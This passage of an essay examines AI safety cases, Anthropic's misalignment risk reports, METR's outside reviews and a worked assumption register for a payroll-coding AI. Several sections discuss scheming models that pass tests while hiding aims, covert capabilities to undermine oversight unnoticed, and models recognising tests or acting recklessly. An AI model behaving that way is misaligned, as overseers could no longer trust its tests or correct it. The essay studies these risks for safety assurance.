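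Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind people of this. Some AI researchers have since suggested that developers write a risk case alongside a safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. A new name probably wouldn't have prevented the Nimrod crash if the same people had filled in the same forms.

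Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, doubts that developers will be able to rule out scheming with confidence if powerful AI arrives within a few years. A capable schemer would look much like a well-behaved model in tests, and nobody has a reliable way to tell them apart. He also worries, as Feakins and colleagues report, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and would rather developers focused on collecting evidence. A company that has to argue that its AI is safe may come to believe its own argument, as the debaters did.

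If Greenblatt is right about scheming, x will stay large in any argument that a model isn't misaligned, and stronger claims about the model's good behavior won't make up for it. The developer would have to rely on backup claims, or say openly that the remaining risk is several percent and explain why it is going ahead.

### Two proposals for better evidence

Feakins and colleagues are more hopeful about safety cases than Greenblatt, but they think AI researchers have adopted the term without most of the method. Engineers in other industries start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. Most of the AI work they surveyed focuses on release. They point out that a jet engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument. A case written at the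 end can become what critics call "paper safety", a document used to justify whatever the company has already built.

The recommended routine tools include a hazard log, which lists each danger and what someone is doing about it. If developers can't remove a danger, they reduce it, and a named owner decides whether to accept what remains, called the residual risk. One example given is a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those percentages measure how often models acted covertly in tests, not the chance that a model is a schemer, so they don't justify accepting a "1% risk of scheming".

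British safety law requires the owner to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think this test also helps with existential catastrophe, where even a negligible chance would seem to make the risk infinite. But it helps only if the owner treats the harm as finite, because no cost is disproportionate to the benefit of preventing infinite harm.

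Navaie focuses on the research that safety cases cite, and wants researchers to scrutinize every safety claim as though it were false. He proposes a code of eight principles, including openness about methods, complete reporting of failures and independent attempts to break important results. The requirements increase with the stakes, so someone exploring an early idea mainly has to label speculation and keep a simple list of uncertainties, while someone whose result will justify releasing a model has to follow the whole code. Navaie wants outsiders to be able to check and dispute claims because he doubts that any finite set of tests could certify a general-purpose model as safe.

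He examined ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result.

Navaie calls these figures indicative. He coded all ten papers himself, and with so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for independent verification runs from 0% to 27.8%. His method would also miss replications published after the original paper. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way. For now, the pilot gives people writing safety cases a good reason to check whether anyone has repeated the experiments they cite, but not an estimate of how often this happens.

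Navaie's code gives weaker guidance on when to stop analysing risks. He writes that any chance of catastrophic failure above zero should be presumed unacceptable until "exhaustive analysis" shows otherwise. As he accepts, no analysis of a general-purpose model can be exhaustive, so a developer who took this rule literally could never release one. Bloomfield and Rushby's requirement to answer every *credible* doubt is easier to apply.

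### What Anthropic's risk reports assume

Anthropic has published several reports that resemble safety cases for misalignment. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic still called the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models, and by August it had raised its rating to "low".

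The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment and covers eight routes to catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or the decisions of a major government. For each kind of misalignment, it breaks the risk into the chance that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

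The report therefore estimates how likely misalignment is, whereas an engineer assuming a breach would take the misalignment as given. Its third claim is that severe misalignment that appears across many situations and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". Its sixth claim is that, if such misalignment does exist, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. This is a backup claim in Strigini's sense, but not a confident one. Most of the reassurance about this kind of misalignment comes from the estimate that it is improbable.

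Probability words like these are hard to combine. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of an unprevented catastrophe is at most 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the chance is at most 2%, so two readers could agree with every sentence and still disagree fivefold about the risk.

The most important claim is the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs that Anthropic would detect. If this is true, the lack of such signs is good evidence that the models aren't seriously misaligned. Much of the other evidence would also lose its value if the claim were false. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic says this itself. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that most of the evidence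 comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize.

Mowshowitz criticizes the sixth claim more strongly. If severe misalignment were widespread and nobody had noticed, he argues, Anthropic would have to be badly wrong about its models, and its safeguards probably wouldn't work as expected. The main claim and the backup claim could therefore fail together. He also doubts that ruling out eight routes rules out the rest, since the authors knew the list when they wrote their answers. A better test would be to assess a route that someone else proposed afterwards.

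According to his summary of the conclusion, Anthropic rated the risk covered by the report as low, although the claims taken at face value would make it very low, because the company was less certain than before. It informally added some risk for the possibility that its own argument was wrong, as Bishop and colleagues do formally with x.

### Who checks the reports

The August report includes a review by Claude, the model family it assesses. A favorable review would be little evidence of alignment, since a misaligned model would presumably give one too. Criticism is more useful because people can check it. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that training may have prepared the models for the tests Anthropic uses to judge them.

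METR has reviewed the reports from outside. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They read only the company's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence but couldn't check the evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

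METR had much more access when it reviewed another section of the same report, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

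METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but readers can't fully judge the assessment themselves. They have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, which is better than having to trust only the company that sells the model.

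Reviewers' access is improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team now has access like an employee's, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers how the company selects outside reviewers and what access they get. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can also demand an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's reviews partly make up for this, but a reviewer invited by the company can't require it to allow another review.

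### One entry in an assumption register

Navaie wants researchers to keep an "uncertainty register", a list of assumptions, known gaps and possible failures that they update as evidence arrives. A developer or its customers could keep one for worst-case assumptions. Each entry would record the reason for the assumption and, as Herley asks of security rules, what would show that it is no longer worth making.

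The following example entry uses invented figures. The company with the payroll server now uses an AI model to write changes to its payroll software.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | In designing the payroll system, we act as though the model may be working against us. We do not claim that it is. |
| Harm route | The model writes a change that sends salaries to the wrong accounts, costing up to $10 million. |
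| Evidence | In 2026, several models did real damage while pursuing tasks recklessly. We have no sign that this model has hidden aims. Our advisers put the chance of the loss at 2–4% a year. |
| Assumed limits | The model can write changes to the payroll software. It has no administrator's password, no access to the bank and no human accomplice. |
| Precaution and cost | An engineer checks each change before anyone installs it. This costs $60,000 a year and should prevent half of the expected loss. |
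| Threshold | 60,000/(0.5 × 10,000,000) = 1.2% a year |
| What would retire it | The model stops working on payroll, a cheaper check does the same job, or the advisers' highest estimate falls below 1.2%. |
| Owner and review date | Head of payroll; twelve months from now |

Both ends of the advisers' range are above the threshold, so the company should pay for the engineer. It doesn't have to decide whether the model is misaligned. A critic can also see from the assumed limits what the entry leaves out. If the company later gives the model access to the bank, the entry no longer covers the danger and someone has to write a new one.

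A year without a loss is likely even if the advisers are right, so it wouldn't justify dropping the assumption. The advisers could lower their estimate if many companies using the same model reported few losses, or if outside testers found a way to measure how the model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

The entry would be even more useful if it listed the risk from recklessness separately from the risk from hidden aims. Suppose the advisers think that hidden aims account for only 0.5 percentage points of the annual risk, and that a new version of the model stops making reckless changes. The remaining 0.5% risk is below the threshold, so the company should stop paying for the check, even though it can't rule out that the model is working against it. At that probability, the check would be worth $60,000 only if the possible loss were more than $24 million.
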